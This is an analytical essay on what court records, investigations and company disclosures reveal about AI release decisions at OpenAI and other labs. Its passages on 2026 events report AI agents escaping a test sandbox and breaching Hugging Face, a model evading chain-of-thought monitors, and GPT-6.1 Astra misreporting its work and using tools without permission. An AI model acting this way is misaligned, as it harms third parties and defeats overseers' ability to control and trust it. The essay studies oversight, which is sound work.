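Most people learned what these witnesses said from reporters, and the reports sometimes conflict. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributed the chaos to Musk. The recording of her deposition would show whom she accused, but the Standard is almost certainly right, because Musk had left OpenAI's board years before the events she was describing.

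### What the trial did not decide

Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept the trial away from the dangers of AI. Before it began, lawyers argued over whether jurors should hear an expert's estimate of 1 to 3% a year for one such risk, Local News Matters reported. When Molo later raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone, the judge stopped him. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Musk's lawyers could use the DSB disputes to argue that Altman was dishonest or that OpenAI had neglected its mission, but they had little reason to examine how OpenAI tested GPT-4 or who received the results.

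On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal reported that she had earlier refused to dismiss the case as untimely because Musk had offered a timeline that put his charity claim within the three-year limit. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

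The jurors decided the date on which the time limit ran out, and never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They were not asked whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors about the DSB. William Savitt, who represented OpenAI, was therefore wrong to say after the verdict that they had found that Musk's "stories were just that: stories, not facts". Anyone on either side who cites the verdict as a judgement on these four episodes is also wrong.

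Musk's interests affected which evidence came out. He owned a rival AI company and, as The Standard pointed out, could gain by hindering OpenAI's business. He told jurors that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether that risk applied to xAI, and Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. A biased plaintiff can still bring out true facts, especially when his opponents can question the same witnesses, as Eddy did with Sutskever. But Musk's lawyers were looking for cases where Altman seemed dishonest, so they had no reason to describe launches where the DSB reviewed a model on time and everyone accepted the result.

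The witnesses also had interests. Sutskever still owned shares in OpenAI, which had gained value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he also ran a competing laboratory, so it is hard to say whether his financial interests would bias his account for or against OpenAI.

Jurors also paid attention to evidence that has little to do with releases. Fortune (2026) reported that a text exchange from the days after Altman's dismissal had inspired many jokes online. Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The messages were written at the time, so they are reliable evidence of the mood that week, but they don't help explain any launch.

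All four episodes happened before OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, and Murati, Sutskever and the outside directors McCauley and Toner have since left. The evidence is therefore much better for judging how OpenAI and Microsoft handled releases in 2022 and 2023 than how OpenAI handles them under its current rules.

### Allegations and documents in other lawsuits

In a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, the plaintiffs state what they intend to prove. Their lawyers often write it before seeing any of the company's files, so they may rely on newspaper reports.

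In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*) after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. Among other things, they alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google presented its new features. Journalists had reported most of the testing allegation the year before, citing anonymous staff. The Raines may be able to prove it, but their complaint does not independently confirm the earlier reports.

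Discovery could let outsiders compare the anonymous accounts with records from the time, if OpenAI produced its test schedule for GPT-4o and the messages between safety staff and Murati, and a party filed them publicly. California's allegations about OpenAI's culture would also be more credible if the state attached previously unseen documents.

*New Mexico v. Meta* has already produced such documents. The state sued Meta in 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. In January 2026, a court filing made public internal messages the state had obtained through discovery. Some concerned Meta's planned AI companion chatbots. Safety staff had objected to letting minors use companions capable of romantic or sexual conversation. One employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls, but that the managers in charge of the chatbots had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision.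 Meta responded that the state had selected documents to give a misleading picture.

The messages are stronger evidence than the Raines' allegation because employees wrote them during the argument, before they knew a court would read them. They show that managers overruled objections from safety staff. They are weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's role because the employee was repeating what managers had said about him, much as Sutskever repeated what Murati had said about Altman.

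## Outside investigations and withheld releases in 2026

The Musk case brought out evidence about launches two or three years after they happened, but in the summer of 2026 outsiders got evidence from inside OpenAI within weeks of the events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

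On 29 July OpenAI (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, would assess how the agents had behaved. Over the next two months OpenAI released one model that it had classed as Critical and withheld that model's successor, which gave people outside the company two recent release decisions to compare.

### Two reports on the same day

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in, and METR and Redwood published one they wrote together. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) could leave readers thinking there were three reports, one from each organization.

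| | OpenAI's report | Joint METR and Redwood report |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| What access did the authors have? | OpenAI's own systems and staff, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike | Six days on the premises over three visits, about 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with nine researchers |
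| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Did it cover decisions by staff? | A few, in outline | No |

The two reports are also not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the data for the joint report and used the investigators' work in its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

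Their seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

Within those limits, the investigators handled the selection problem well. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that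 the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Someone reading court exhibits can't make this check, because they see only what the lawyers filed.

The investigators also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that these agents had misled them. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100.

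Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in. They admitted that these concerns had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting, but stood by their conclusions. The admission makes them more credible, although readers can't tell which passages were affected.

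For a thorough investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). In August, investigators got most of the relevant transcripts and some interviews.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American air crash investigations. Crash investigators routinely examine an airline's management as well as its aircraft, so an equivalent body for AI could have asked who let the tests continue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by researchers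 from many institutions, argues more generally that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

### What OpenAI revealed about its own staff

The best evidence in either report about how people at OpenAI made decisions comes from OpenAI. OpenAI described several occasions on which staff saw part of the problem before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.
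- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

The agents regained internet access the day after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report by writing that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI wrote, more gently, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

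These admissions are valuable because they are dated, specific and embarrassing. They show that on 27 June the advice came from whoever was on call, and that by July what one team knew in May still hadn't reached the people who needed it. But OpenAI didn't explain the advice or identify who accepted it. It wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", which leaves open what the leaders responsible for research knew.

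The advice of 27 June also falls within the dates OpenAI set for the outside investigators, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could have examined the advice if one of their seven questions had been about OpenAI's response.

A launch schedule could have influenced the decision to resume testing quickly, because OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards its models need before release. There is no direct evidence that it did, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible.

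In July, OpenAI told Fortune that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the break-in (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). That review produced the technical report, but in August OpenAI wrote that it was still separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. If it published that second review, outsiders might learn why staff let the June test continue.

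### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

While the investigators were making their visits, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, which it said had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reports that the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, after test results from the previous few days. OpenAI published this account before it could know how the launch would turn out, so hindsight can't have shaped it as it may have shaped the company's postmortems.

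The pause in Astra work that followed was separate from two others. After the break-in, OpenAI had stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted in August that the company had not said when the largest of these would resume. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

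On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model two days later. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got access first, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

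OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but did not say how far it had moved the launch.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it judged the safeguards sufficient, and wrote in the same post that it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming". On 3 September it reported that it had performed new rounds of this testing. It therefore seems to have announced its judgement while some tests were still running. OpenAI may have been ready to cancel the launch if they went badly, but it didn't say what result would have been bad enough. The same information was missing from the accounts of GPT-4o's fallback plan.

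Most of the results that OpenAI chose to publish favoured release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Sol did so in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

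OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. On launch day, it disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI answered that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

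That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, though OpenAI was also relying on the monitoring as one of Astra's safeguards. The disclosure is strong evidence that a decline on one safety measure did not automatically block a launch. Someone must have weighed the decline against the improvements, but OpenAI did not say who. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, it wrote only "we" and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or name an executive.

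### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

In a statement printed in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and in how it told users about the work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from becoming "lazy" and giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

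*Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), from the Greek site Reporter.gr, relayed more detail from the Journal. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people want. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) added that OpenAI was expected to build the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

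All these articles depend on Jain and the Journal, which had interviewed Jain. The reasons for the decision therefore come from one company, mostly through one executive. Jain was well placed to know the test results but has a professional interest in showing that safety staff are effective. The articles contain no account from a tester or from anyone who wanted to release the model.

The accounts attribute the decision only to "OpenAI" or "the company" and give no date for it. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it. OpenAI may have decided weeks before the Journal's story or on the same day.

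Jain said OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it offers to users, but did not cite a written threshold. After the sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception even when other measures looked good. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise closely. The Preparedness Framework may also have applied. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it argued that a model at the Critical level could do severe harm by acting without authorisation, even if no user wanted it to. A successor that exceeded its authority more often would have weakened the case that its safeguards were adequate. But it isn't public whether OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical.

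OpenAI could have held the model back for the sake of safety, its reputation or the quality of the product, and any of these reasons would have led to the same decision. It gave up a more capable product the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models, which suggests a real commercial cost. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that the company had introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and that a spokesperson promised others soon. Business customers also have little use for an assistant that misreports its work or uses tools without permission.

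### How much one refusal proves

On the more favourable reading, a safety check worked. OpenAI had a planned launch window for the model, which had better results on some measures, but withheld it after tests found it less honest and less obedient than its predecessor. In contrast, OpenAI released the 2025 update, trusting good scores over testers' doubts. If Jain's account is accurate, the withheld release shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI.

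It also makes the GPT-6 Astra launch look a little better. In the same month, OpenAI released one model after finding a decline in one area and withheld another after finding declines in two. The difference could reflect careful judgement, since the released model had improved on alignment overall and the withheld one had got worse. It could also reflect changed circumstances. By late September OpenAI had disclosed more incidents, paused training and joined calls for the industry to slow down, so releasing a less obedient model would have been much harder to defend.

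The less favourable reading starts from how little outsiders know about the launches that OpenAI approved. Suppose, with invented rates, that a strict company refuses one launch in five and a lax one refuses one in twenty. By the end of September, outsiders knew of four GPT-6 models, of which OpenAI had released three and withheld one. If the four decisions were independent, the chance of exactly one refusal would be:

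- strict company: 4 × 0.20 × 0.80³ ≈ 0.41
- lax company: 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.17

The record would then multiply the odds that OpenAI is strict by about 2.4. That is useful evidence, but a reader who started with odds of 1 to 4 would still think OpenAI less likely than not to be strict. The calculation also leaves out any models that OpenAI quietly dropped or repaired, and it counts the refusal as a safety decision, though whether it was one is part of the dispute.

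A refusal to release a model would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the required score before running the tests, or if it had no other new model to sell. It would be even stronger if we knew that an executive had wanted to launch and lost the argument.

### Pauses and delays with less evidence

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), an agent in training had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. Like the August pauses, this one is weak evidence about how companies decide on launches, because pausing training doesn't require the company to disappoint customers or withdraw a planned product.

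Anthropic's pauses have the same limitation. The company disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Stopping an evaluation can even leave less evidence for a later release decision, unless the company completes the missed work before launch.

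Meta's case is about a release, but there is even less evidence for it. In September ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so an example of a company pacing itself helped his argument. To assess the delay, outsiders would need to know the original launch date, the test result that changed it and what Meta fixed in the meantime.

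### Newer ways to get evidence

Amodei called in September for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. PYMNTS reported that 22 scientists and other experts, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had also asked policymakers to place auditors inside frontier companies.

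OpenAI's agreement to admit four groups in November is a first step. An assessor who happened to be on site during a launch might learn when the last results arrived. To establish who approved the release, the assessor would need the Safety Advisory Group's records and more freedom to publish than Apollo's terms allow.

**Incident disclosure.** At the Australian inquiry, Kwon promised early notice. California's SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify. The state also keeps individual reports confidential.

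The dates in incident reports can show what a company knew when it decided to release a model, even though the reports don't describe the decision itself. OpenAI released Astra after learning of the Medicare breach but before telling the Australian government about it, so somebody at the company knew of another serious incident when Astra launched. A regulator could now ask specifically whether the people who approved the launch knew about it.

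Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and can fine it for giving false or misleading information. A well-drafted request could cover the release decision itself, for example by asking for the record of who approved Astra and what they had read. However, the Commission has to protect trade secrets, and such requests are not normally public. Outsiders may not know whether it has sent one, and might learn the result only if it imposed a fine.

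On 30 September Reuters reported that an official had confirmed a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC enforces American consumer protection law, and one of its usual concerns is whether a company misled consumers. It can demand internal documents and testimony, so it could compare what a company said about its safety testing with the information that the people approving a launch had. It normally keeps this material confidential unless it brings a case, and many inquiries end without one.

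**The Senate.** Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September. A senator acting alone can only ask for information, but a committee can subpoena documents, question executives under oath and publish what it gets. The Senate is therefore the most likely of these bodies to make internal records public. An inquiry into a break-in would cover release decisions only if senators asked about them, and their 2024 hearing produced little detail about any launch.

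Anthropic's move to the stock market gives outsiders another kind of document, the prospectus. An American company that sells shares to the public must publish one describing its important risks, and investors can sue if it is materially false or misleading. According to a September PYMNTS headline, Anthropic's plans project $518 billion in spending. Spending on that scale gives managers a strong reason to release products on schedule.

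Anyone can read a prospectus, but lawyers write it to describe risks in general terms, and it is unlikely to record who approved a particular model. After listing, a company must also tell investors about important changes to its business. If it dropped a product it had counted on for revenue, it might have to explain why. A shareholder who thought the explanation was false could sue and, if the court did not dismiss the case, use discovery to request the e-mails behind the decision.
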